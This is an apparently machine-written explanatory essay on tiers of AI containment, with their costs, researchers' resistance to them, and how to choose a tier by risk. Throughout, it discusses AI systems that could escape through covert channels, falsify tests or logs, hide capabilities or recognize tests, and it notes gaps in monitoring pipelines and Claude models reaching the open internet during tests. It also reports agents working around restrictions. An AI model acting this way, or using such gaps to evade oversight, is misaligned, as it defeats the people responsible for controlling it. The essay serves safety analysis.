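# Light, medium and heavy AI containment: choosing between security and usability

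## What AI containment is and how the three tiers are defined

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means putting barriers around an AI system so that it can access and change only what its developers allow, and so that they can trust what they observe of it. One such barrier is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can use only certain files, network connections and system functions. Another is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside a real one. A third is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Most of these tools predate the current interest in AI, because computer security has always had to deal with untrusted programs.

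In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except whoever called it. In his example, retold in Schroeder de Witt's *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), a customer gives confidential data to a service program, and the program's owner receives a bill for the work. If the program writes the bill, it can hide some of the customer's data in the exact amount. Letting the customer write the bill closes that route. Other routes, which Lampson called covert channels, are harder to find because nobody built them to carry information. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Lampson doubted that anyone could guarantee confinement in even a moderately complex system.

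Lampson was thinking of a program written by a person. But nobody can tell from an advanced AI system's code what the system can do or what goals it will pursue, so researchers test it to find out.

### A tool for testing

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks. A prudent team will test an AGI at length before using it, but a system as capable as its testers could make the testing itself dangerous.

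A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described what they expected an unsafe system to try. They based this on the "basic AI drives" thesis that almost any goal will lead an advanced AI to seek survival, self-improvement and more resources. The system may falsify tests or monitoring so that researchers think it safe, or gain access to more resources. It may also plant dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software stored in hardware devices, or break into computers on the internet.

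An AI system can fake a test result or alter firmware without a network connection, which is why Babcock and colleagues reject the air gap as a complete answer. Disconnecting the system from the network does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware.

They acknowledge that the drives thesis may be wrong, but suggest that it would still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem could be. This is a fair reason to design for a hostile system. However, a barrier against an intelligent opponent is generally more burdensome than one against a bug, and the 2016 paper gives accidents and defects as the source of the risk.

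The three authors do not consider containment a long-term solution, and they quote the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought it "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They see it as a way to build and test systems with more robust safety properties. One such property is value learning, in which the AI learns what humans value and acts to promote it. Another is corrigibility, meaning that the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both would not need containment, but experience with software suggests that developers will not get either right on the first attempt.

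Yampolskiy (2011) had earlier set an equally modest goal in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposing a protocol that "might delay" harm from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) later gave a theoretical reason for pessimism, drawn from the study of what programs can compute. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would do harm. This result limits any container that relies on predicting what the AI will do. It does not apply to a barrier that blocks certain actions regardless of the AI's goals, because the barrier does not depend on that prediction. In any case, a laboratory only needs the container to hold while the tests run and the test results to be true.

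### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* turns this purpose into six requirements:

1. Information enters and leaves only through channels that the developers intended.
2. The logs are honest, so the record of what the AI did matches what it did.
3. The checks on the AI are reliable, even if it would prefer a different result.
4. Researchers can reproduce a test.
5. They can securely reset the container to a known state.
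6. Each test is isolated from the others, so that nothing from one run can influence the next.

Only the ban on unintended channels concerns escape in the ordinary sense. The other requirements on the list keep the test results reliable. If the AI can rewrite its own log, the container has failed at its main job even if nothing leaks, because the developers may release the system based on a false record. A container that nobody can reset fails in the same way, because the AI could leave itself a note in storage and read it during the next test.

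Researchers now put even more weight on evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define an AI sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment for testing under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. By "sandbox" they mean the whole experimental set-up, so their term is closer to a container than to a sandbox in the narrow software sense. Most of their definition maps easily onto the older list. Intervention is the exception, since none of the six requirements asks for a way to stop a test that is going wrong. (The 2017 guidelines do supply one in the form of tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect an anomaly.)

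Singh and colleagues illustrate the definition with a warehouse robot whose real gripper handles a load on a test stand. A safety relay trips if the contact force goes beyond the permitted range, and the force measurements are preserved with the controller version and the gripper's calibration. Singh and colleagues also want a written account of what the test left out, such as contact with a person. Their rule is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. If the calibration file is missing, even a complete record of the forces may not support a claim that the gripper is safe to touch. Babcock and colleagues give less detail, but the rule follows from wanting honest logs and reliable checks.

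When engineers cannot close an unintended channel, the standard advice since Lampson has been to narrow it so that less information gets through. Schroeder de Witt argues that this limits the information but may not limit the harm. Unlike an ordinary leaky program, an AI that can reason about its receiver has reason to pick out the most damaging fact in a file. If the AI and the receiver share enough background knowledge, they don't need to use the channel to agree on which fact to send, so a single bit can tell the receiver whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis.

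According to Schroeder de Witt, small leaks mean small harm if the sender does not act strategically, if the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or if the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. Much therefore depends on whether anyone outside can receive the leak. An AI under test may have no accomplice to receive its one bit. That is much less safe to assume where several AI systems work side by side, and the number of bits leaked is then a poor measure of how good the container is.

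### Why the authors proposed tiers

Earlier writers had mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence. Paul Christiano took up this question in his 2010 essay *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, hoping that a boxed AI could be made to produce a safe one. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and find considerable difficulties even with this restriction.

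If the AI is assumed to be superintelligent, and so able to carry out any exploit that is theoretically possible, a container is acceptable only if there are strong theoretical reasons to think nothing can bypass it. Few measures meet this standard, and those that might are very awkward to work with. For example, a developer could restrict the AI to a handful of yes/no answers, or run it under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout.

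Babcock and colleagues think researchers are unlikely to accept such handicaps. People who expect their project to fall short of human-level AI have the least reason to, and in a competitive field anyone who accepted them would fall behind. The literature therefore had proposals for the most dangerous system imaginable but very little for the systems people were about to build. Weaker AIs can also escape, and a measure their developers use does more to prevent that than a better one they don't use.

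The 2017 guidelines accept the earlier focus on superintelligence as reasonable, because containing a superintelligence is very hard, people misjudge both the risk and the difficulty, and whether containment works matters more than how fast it runs. But they criticize the discussion for stopping there, and claim to be the first to deal meaningfully with anything lighter. They list seven subproblems, one of which is the trade-off between security and usability, meaning how far developers can continue their normal work with a measure in place. The guidelines were republished in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Next-Generation Ethics*.

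### Two sets of definitions

Light, medium and heavy containment appear in both papers, under definitions that differ more than the shared names suggest.

The 2016 paper defines the tiers only by how much they burden a project, not by how well they contain an AI. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, which for most programmers means reading some documentation and changing some code. Medium containment requires noticeable compromises, and heavy containment severely hinders the work.

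A year later, Babcock and colleagues redefine the tiers, using a different criterion for each. Heavy containment must be reliable enough for researchers to be confident that nobody, including a superintelligence, will circumvent it. Light containment must be simple and convenient enough that researchers will agree to use it even when they do not believe they are close to human-level AI. Medium containment may add "modest costs and overheads", provided they stay within the same order of magnitude.

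| Tier | Definition in *The AGI Containment Problem* | Definition in Babcock and colleagues' 2017 guidelines | Examples from the guidelines | Intended user in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Costs about as much as using a software library | Simple and convenient enough that researchers will deploy it | Software sandboxes, hardware virtualization, network firewalls | Groups that have no AGI yet and must hold one only until they notice their breakthrough |
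| Medium | Brings noticeable compromises | Adds modest costs, within the same order of magnitude | Real-time outside supervision tested by drills, instruction-level virtualization, specialized hardware, keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs | Responsible researchers who know that their system may reach human level |
| Heavy | Severely hinders the work | Gives strong theoretical reason for confidence that nobody can circumvent it | A few yes/no answers as the only output, homomorphic encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Anyone whose system may be superintelligent |

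The guidelines also apply the tiers to the single task of keeping sensitive information from the AI. Light containment means withholding that information, perhaps with a content filter to catch any that slips into a large dataset. Medium containment confines the AI to a virtual environment with few clues about the outside world. Heavy containment places all of the AI's own computation inside a virtual world, with a theoretical guarantee that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about the real one. The guidelines express doubt that anyone can obtain such a guarantee. In this example, the tiers differ more clearly in strength of assurance than in expense, though expense presumably rises as well.

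### Where cost and reliability come apart

The two sets of definitions agree on many containment measures, since strong containment has usually made systems harder to use. A label is most likely to mislead someone choosing a measure when the definitions disagree about it.

The 2016 definitions class a very reliable measure that adds little overhead as light, so the label doesn't show how reliable it is. The same measure meets the 2017 definitions of both light and heavy. Later in the same discussion, however, Babcock and colleagues describe heavy measures as having high reliability "but with a very high cost", which would exclude it from heavy. They count a reliable measure that adds little computing time but conflicts with developers' tools as medium until someone fixes the conflict. They don't discuss a measure without such a conflict, perhaps because nobody had one in 2017.

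In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a software layer between an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, for example by running code) and the outside world will block every forbidden action on a fixed list. The proof allows the AI to attempt any action on the list and assumes nothing about its ability, so a more capable AI does not weaken it. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with four kinds of action on the list. The agent can read files only inside its own workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. A computer checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

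The drawback is that the list has to be short. If the developers add a general command line to it, the method guarantees only what the command line itself enforces, which is usually not much. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath to limit the damage from them. On its own, then, the method falls short of heavy containment in the 2017 sense. Its place on the 2016 scale depends on the agent's job. It would be light for a team whose agent only reads files, because it might hardly affect that work, and heavy for a team whose agent has to write and run arbitrary programs, because that agent would lose most of its usefulness.

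A measure can also hinder the work while providing little security. The 2016 definitions class such a measure as heavy if it hinders the work badly enough, and a reader could easily take "heavy" to mean "safe". Under the 2017 definitions, it is not heavy, and if it hinders the work too much to be medium, it has no tier. The air gap is close to a real example. *The AGI Containment Problem* treats it as expensive for what it delivers, and, as already described, the AI can still tamper with tests, monitors and hardware.

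Read loosely, the medium tier's limit of "the same order of magnitude" allows anything up to a factor of ten. If containment made training nine times slower, a three-day run would take almost a month, and a team that used to manage a hundred experiments a year would manage eleven. Hardly anyone would call that slowdown modest. Babcock and colleagues give no figure for what they would accept, and one of their examples may not fit the definition. They list instruction-level virtualization as medium, but two sections later they write that instruction-level emulation "imposes heavy computational overhead". If the two names refer to the same technique, as they seem to, it belongs in medium only for a team that can tolerate the slowdown.

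Some of the heavy examples look doubtful as well. A very inaccessible site makes physical interference difficult, but it is hard to see what theoretical guarantee remoteness provides against an AI with a working data link. Existing software does not qualify either. Babcock and colleagues found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. Very little may meet the 2017 definition of heavy containment if it is read strictly.

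The tier labels are also applied inconsistently, sometimes to single measures and sometimes to whole systems. The guidelines describe containment as nested layers, with a light system using some of the layers of a medium one, and a medium system some of the layers of a heavy one. On that description, a heavier system is at least as protective as a lighter one because it includes everything the lighter one has. But when single measures are graded by how much they reduce usability, a heavier measure isn't necessarily more protective. These effects on usability also add up, so a dozen light measures, each no trouble by itself, may together slow a team enough to count as medium.

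Other authors have graded protection along one dimension at a time. Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strength of the guarantee and leave out cost. The lowest grade covers only tested cases, the next covers a stated distribution of inputs, and the highest covers every action the AI could take. Ordinary sandboxes get the lowest grade. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on isolating malicious AI systems, describes a scheme by Nevo and colleagues with five security levels, each with stricter operational requirements than the one below. That scheme addresses a narrower problem, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). But an operator can check whether a site meets a list of requirements much more easily than whether a measure is "convenient" or whether confidence in it is justified.

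A project leader can't use either of those rankings to judge whether the team will put up with a measure, a question Babcock and colleagues had noticed everyone skipping. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences for AI agents, still notes that sandboxing can add overhead and force a trade-off between safety and usability. The tiers are most useful as a rough scale of how much burden each measure imposes, with a separate note on what it can stop and how this is known. "Heavy" is then best kept for very burdensome measures that are intended to hold against a superintelligent system. A measure that imposes little burden and has a strong guarantee can be classed as light, with its guarantee noted, and is the first thing to look for.

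## What containment costs and why researchers resist it

Whether a containment measure counts as light or medium depends largely on how much it burdens a project. A measure can use extra computing and take people time, both to set up and to work with every day. It may also stop the AI from doing things it could otherwise do, and it may delay the whole project. Only the computing is billed, so the other burdens are easy to leave out of a budget.

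### Sorting the costs

People who work on making AI systems behave as intended call the extra burden of doing so the "alignment tax". *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, divides it into three. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with its unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

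Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for the lost performance. If a model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its earlier performance, the tax is 100%. The same method works for containment, where it measures lost function and computing overhead in the same unit.

The two taxes fall on different people, though. Alignment training changes the model that customers receive, and Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive when customers can easily switch to another supplier. Developers mostly remove testing containment before release, so customers never notice it, but it gives the developers extra work and makes them wait.

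Containers should take less work to set up with practice. Leike recalls that aligning GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took about nine months, and that the process later took only three because the team could reuse data and code. A laboratory that has built one container can presumably reuse much of it as well. But Leike adds that existing alignment techniques will stop working at some level of ability, and a container built for a weak model may likewise stop working for a stronger one. The first container will also probably take a lot of work. Babcock and colleagues found that existing sandboxing tools were not designed for programs spread over many connected machines, which is how developers train large models, and expected most of the tools to need considerable adaptation or to be unsuitable.

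### What an AI loses inside a container

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much function coding agents lose under containment. They ran twelve agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. Each agent worked first with full freedom and then under restrictions modelled on those of large organizations. The strictest restrictions took away the agent's administrator rights and let it reach only a fixed list of about 200 internet domains and write to only a few folders.

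Under the strictest version, success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points for every agent, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18 points.

Some of this was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks required something that the restrictions forbade. Without those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Much of the added cost came from agents trying to work around the restrictions. When Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent a hundred times on each of two tasks, with and without restrictions, its median cost roughly tripled on both. They attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not install it normally. The agents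 learned about the restrictions only from error messages, so a team that explains the rules to its agents might pay less.

Removing the agents' administrator rights, the mildest restriction, caused most of the drop in their success rate. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the average fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without those rights, and to 65.1% when the network and file restrictions were added. A team that expects the network restrictions to cause most of the loss may be mistaken.

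Software sandboxes and firewalls usually count as light containment, yet here a combination of them made one agent 2.7 times as expensive. That is within the same order of magnitude, but few researchers would call it convenient. The combination therefore belongs in the medium tier for a team that relies on that agent, though another team might hardly notice it. Davidovich and colleagues offer an easy way to find out in advance, by checking whether a known solution to each task still works under the restrictions. Success fell by 15.8 points on tasks where the known solution broke but another remained possible, compared with only two points, too little to distinguish from chance, on tasks where it still worked.

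These figures come from one benchmark, with three attempts per task. They measure only how the restrictions affect usability, not how much security they provide.

Lost function also matters when a laboratory is testing a model. If the model fails at tasks inside the container that it could do outside, the test understates its ability, and the laboratory may then choose weaker containment than the model needs.

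### What monitoring costs

Monitoring restricts the AI less but needs more computing. The most useful published figure is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model, including much of the work in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially with the type of work.

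The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Running the investigators only on suspicious cases keeps the overhead down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

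OpenAI's monitoring mostly fits one of the medium tier's examples: redundant, real-time outside supervision tested by drills. Its 20% overhead is noticeable but far below a factor of ten. The system is too elaborate to be light, since it needs people on call and access to the model's internal activity. It isn't heavy either, because detectors can miss things and nobody has a theoretical proof that a superintelligent system could not fool them.

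The match is imperfect in places. An agent can run a great many commands in a minute, so half an hour is a long time. The stages may not back each other up either, because the investigators seem to depend on the detectors to pass cases on, and anything the detectors miss may not get a second look. OpenAI describes simulated attacks on its security boundaries, but mentions no drills for the staff who answer the alerts.

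The total cost also depends on how much of the computing is monitored. At 20%, a laboratory that monitors a quarter of its computing spends only 5% more on computing overall. In Leike's more extreme example, the alignment work for a new system costs 1% as much as developing the system, so a 1,000% tax on that work raises its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a team spends $2m a month on computing, of which $500,000 is monitored, and employs ten researchers at $40,000 a month each. Two researchers spend a month setting up the container. After that, everyone loses half an hour of each eight-hour day to tasks such as waiting for approvals and copying files in and out. At some point the team has to stop all work for two weeks to move to a stricter set-up.

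| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Two researchers for a month | $80,000, once |
| Monitoring | 20% of $500,000 | $100,000 a month |
| Lost working time | One sixteenth of $400,000 | $25,000 a month |
| Two-week stoppage | Half of a month's total spending of $2.4m | $1.2m, each time |

Delay is the main cost. One stoppage costs as much as a year of monitoring, or nearly ten months of monitoring and lost working time combined. Over a full year, monitoring and lost working time together cost $1.5m, which is more than one stoppage but much less than two.

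The $1.2m is the cost if everything sits idle. In practice, researchers can write up results, and some of the computers can do other work. If half of the resources can be put to other use, the stoppage costs $600,000. Neither figure includes any income the team loses by releasing its product late, which for a commercial laboratory could be the largest cost. OpenAI gives no price for its two-week pause in RL training in August 2026, but says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

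The $25,000 for lost working time is probably too low, because it counts only salaries. If the project can move only as fast as its researchers, losing a sixteenth of their time makes a twelve-month project last about 24 days longer, and the team has to pay for its computers during those days too. The extra bill is about $1.9m, more than the stoppage. This is the extreme case, since a training run can continue overnight unattended, but counting only salaries still underestimates what a clumsy sandbox costs.

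### Why researchers resist

A researcher who works in a container loses time to it, while most of the benefit goes to the employer or to strangers. Setting it up also delays the first result. Nobody can see an escape that containment prevented, and a researcher who doubts that the system could ever be dangerous expects no benefit at all. Competition from rivals who don't use containment adds to the pressure to skip it, but Leike points out that even without competition, safety techniques are unattractive when they add effort and delay.

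Babcock and colleagues predicted this resistance but offered no data on it. However, people have resisted ordinary computer security for decades, and there are studies of why.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the individual employee, and on those the employee perceived for the company. Beautement and colleagues proposed that organizations treat employees' willingness to comply as a budget. In their account, people follow security rules up to a certain point, after which compliance declines.

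If AI researchers behave the same way, nobody can judge a containment measure on its own. A team that would have accepted a sandbox in January may refuse it in June because of four other measures introduced in between. Seventeen interviews are a small basis for a general theory, but *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that one reason employees did not comply was that they saw security as conflicting with productive work.

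An older study shows how people work around security rules they find burdensome. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from a technology company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. Some blamed the rules. One employee wrote each new password on paper because it had to be changed every month, so a rule meant to limit the damage from a stolen password made passwords easier to steal.

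The technology company also required individual passwords for group work. Employees thought this made no sense and shared their passwords. Adams and Sasse found that such workarounds can spread, because people who have to get round one rule lose respect for the others. Similarly, a researcher in an AI laboratory might copy results out of a sandbox through a personal account because the approved route is slow. This would open an unintended channel, and the researcher may take the next rule less seriously.

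Adams and Sasse found that most users were security-conscious as long as they saw a need for it. At the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. By contrast, one manager who had never seen any hacking did not think it was a problem. This is a difficulty for containment, because an AI that behaves well for months gives its developers little reason to believe in the threat. OpenAI tightened its containment after an incident.

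### Evidence from software developers

AI researchers are more like software developers who use AI agents than like office workers in the 1990s. They have little in common with those office workers, since they understand computers better and can more easily remove a security barrier.

*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, includes a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used such agents. Of those 68, 35 had never run an agent in an isolated environment, and seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Another seven people had tried an isolated environment and given it up. People who had tried one, including those who still used it, complained of slow or difficult file sharing, crashes, and familiar tools that did not work inside. The sample is small, but a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so ignorance of the risk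 is unlikely to be the only reason people avoid isolation.

Security work often has to wait when it competes with other work. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study of the German software industry, participants described the extra coordination, documentation and testing that security requires. This extra work led to conflicts over priorities, and companies sometimes reduced or postponed security work as a result. This can happen even if nobody opposes security, simply because a feature has a deadline and the sandbox doesn't.

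Some developers do restrict their agents without being asked. In interviews reported in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one participant was alarmed to realize that an agent could run scripts on his computer. Another took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not want. Both cases fit the compliance budget well. The second developer was protecting his own code, so he benefited from the restriction as well as putting up with the inconvenience.

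Resistance also depends on the type of measure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would persuade them to give coding agents more autonomy. About a third of the responses mentioned limits such as permissions, approval checkpoints and protection for sensitive data. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access and change "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found supervision more demanding were also more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand, an early sign of approval fatigue. This is only a correlation, and a third factor, such as overwork, might cause both. Still, the study suggests that many developers accept fixed limits more readily than constant supervision. A measure that takes half an hour to set up and then runs by itself will probably meet less resistance than one that interrupts people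 for a minute thirty times a day.

### When the resistance is right

A researcher who refuses a containment measure may have judged correctly that it isn't worth the trouble. Herley (2009) defends ordinary computer users in this way in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley argues that security experts treat users' time as free and weigh their advice against the worst that could happen, while users care about what usually happens.

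Herley's test is that security advice should burden users less than the harm it prevents. According to Herley, about 0.37% of users fell victim each year to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into revealing their passwords. If each victim spends ten hours recovering, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the checking prevented every attack, it would take 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does, so they were right to ignore the advice.

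The same test works for containment. In the worked example, containment costs the team $1.5m a year in monitoring and lost working time. Suppose it halves the yearly chance of a serious escape. If that chance was originally 10%, the spending is worthwhile if an escape would do more than $30m of damage. If it was 1%, the damage would have to exceed $300m. For a team training a small program to sort photographs, the chance is close to zero, so its researchers are right to refuse containment.

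Herley's argument is weaker for more capable systems. The phishing calculation relies on a known number of victims, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI escapes. Years without an incident are weak evidence about the next model if it can do things no earlier model could. A researcher who believes the risk is low may therefore have much less evidence than an ordinary user who believes the same about phishing.

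Researchers who object to containment may calculate their own laboratory's losses correctly, but they leave out most of the people an escape would harm. Herley's users were mostly deciding about their own time, and their banks usually refunded stolen money, whereas an escaped AI could harm people who had no say in the decision. Suppose again that the chance of an escape is 10% a year, that containment halves it for $1.5m a year, and that an escape would cost the laboratory $20m and everyone else $100m. Containment then reduces the laboratory's own expected losses by $1m a year, which is less than it costs. When everyone's losses are counted, the reduction is $6m a year, or four times the cost.

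## Deciding which tier an AI system needs

Babcock and colleagues base the choice of tier on what the developers think they are building. Light containment is for a team that expects to stop short of human-level AI, medium containment is for a team that knows its system may reach that level, and heavy containment is for superintelligence. They left a proper analysis of the risk at each level to later work.

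*The AGI Containment Problem* says that nothing beyond light containment seemed necessary for AI research in 2016, because human-level AI still required breakthroughs. But it says light containment would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

AI has since moved a long way towards that condition. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR thought it was probably still unable to automate leading research projects fully and reliably over several weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the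 company's early-warning threshold for automating research and development. An AI that can do AI research can help to build its own successor, which is close to the self-improvement that worried Babcock and colleagues. The 2016 advice therefore no longer fits the leading laboratories, though it still fits a team that trains a small model for one narrow job.

The match between tiers and teams reflects how much containment each kind of team will tolerate, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the team's system is. The match also depends on what developers believe about their own project, and a team that dislikes containment has a motive to believe that human-level AI is far off.

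### Testing a system before knowing what it can do

Testing a system requires a container, and the team has to choose that container before it has any results. Testing first therefore doesn't free the team from relying on belief. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that a test meant to find out whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

One hypothetical example is an AI as capable as a very clever human, trained to get high scores at the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. The AI finds these bugs too. If the software that reports the score to the AI can handle larger numbers, a still higher score is possible, so the AI looks for bugs in that software and ends up running code on the server it runs on. Hardly anyone would put a game-playing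 program in more than light containment, and its developers wouldn't learn that it could break out until it had done so.

Something similar has happened in real tests, though because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, which is standard in such tests because testers want to see everything a model can do. Without those safeguards, the container matters more during the test than it would after release.

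Even safe tests are a poor basis for choosing a container, because they mostly establish the least a system can do, and the container has to withstand the most. When a model fails a task, the testers don't know whether a better prompt or better tools would have helped. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

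Babcock and colleagues concluded that a container should stay secure even if the AI turns out to be significantly more intelligent than expected. A team that follows this advice chooses a tier based on the highest plausible estimate of the AI's intelligence, and accepts that containment will often be stricter than the system needed. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo drawn from a meeting of experts, makes a similar proposal for classifying AI systems by risk. It proposes a safety buffer at each boundary, so that a borderline system goes into the higher class. The buffer would be wider where measurement is worse and in the more dangerous classes.

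Developers also have some information about a model before its first test. Caputo and colleagues suggest making a forecast before training starts, based on the model's planned computing power, data and design. Developers use the forecast to assign the model a provisional class and start some safeguards at once. They then test the model at intervals during training, when the main training ends, and after later training adds to its abilities. At each step, they choose the container using evidence from a slightly weaker version of the same system.

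Using tests to choose a tier works only if an AI's ability grows gradually. Babcock and colleagues distinguish a soft takeoff, in which developers have time to learn about an AI by experiment, from a hard takeoff, in which its ability rises very rapidly after some critical point. In a hard takeoff, a test from last week may be a poor guide to what the model can do now. They found that experts disagree about which kind to expect, so a team that cannot rule out a hard takeoff has a reason to give up some usability for a wider safety margin.

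### A breakthrough that nobody notices

Babcock and colleagues also considered a team that accidentally builds human-level AI while using a design meant for a narrower range of tasks. Unaware of this, the team would run its experiment without the precautions it would otherwise have taken. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was particularly relevant here, because it would only have to hold until the team realized what it had built.

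Finding a containment failure could take a long time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while collecting records to share with METR. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had missed it. An intrusion into someone else's computer is a definite event that leaves a trace, and by then Anthropic was looking for one.

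A rise in general ability is harder to spot. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible reading, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it. If specialists with inside access are this uncertain about what a system has achieved, a small team with other work may never have a clear moment when it discovers that a system's general ability has risen.

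A plan to use light containment "until we notice something" is too vague. The team should write down beforehand which tests it will run, how often, and which results will require moving to medium containment. This is easier to agree on before anyone has a promising model they don't want to delay.

### Comparing the cost with the loss avoided

Once a team has some idea of the danger, it can check whether each tier meets Herley's test that security should cost less than the harm it prevents. Each year, a measure is worth at most the damage an accident would do multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of one. Suppose an accident would cost $500m. If a measure cuts its yearly chance from 2% to 0.5%, it is worth up to 1.5% of $500m, or $7.5m a year. If it cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.05%, it is worth up to $750,000 a year. A measure that costs $3m a year would be worth buying in the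 first case but not in the second.

The same calculation can compare all three tiers. Suppose the team already has light containment. Medium containment would remove three quarters of the remaining risk for an extra $3m a year, and heavy containment would remove 95% of it for an extra $20m. The table gives the expected yearly loss plus the extra cost of containment.

| Yearly chance of the accident under light containment | Stay with light | Move to medium | Move to heavy |
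|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **$1m** | $3.25m | $20.05m |
| 2% | $10m | **$5.5m** | $20.5m |
| 20% | $100m | $28m | **$25m** |

A different tier is best in each row, even though the measures and their prices don't change. On these figures, medium containment is the best choice when the chance is between 0.8% and 17%. That range is wide, so a team wouldn't need an exact probability if it were confident that the true one fell within it.

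Nobody can be that confident at present. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of human extinction in the coming decades at 25%. The periods may differ, but extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so the disagreement is probably larger than the gap between those two numbers. Both estimates are also for the whole world, whereas a project leader needs one for a single system in a single container. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and thinks it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

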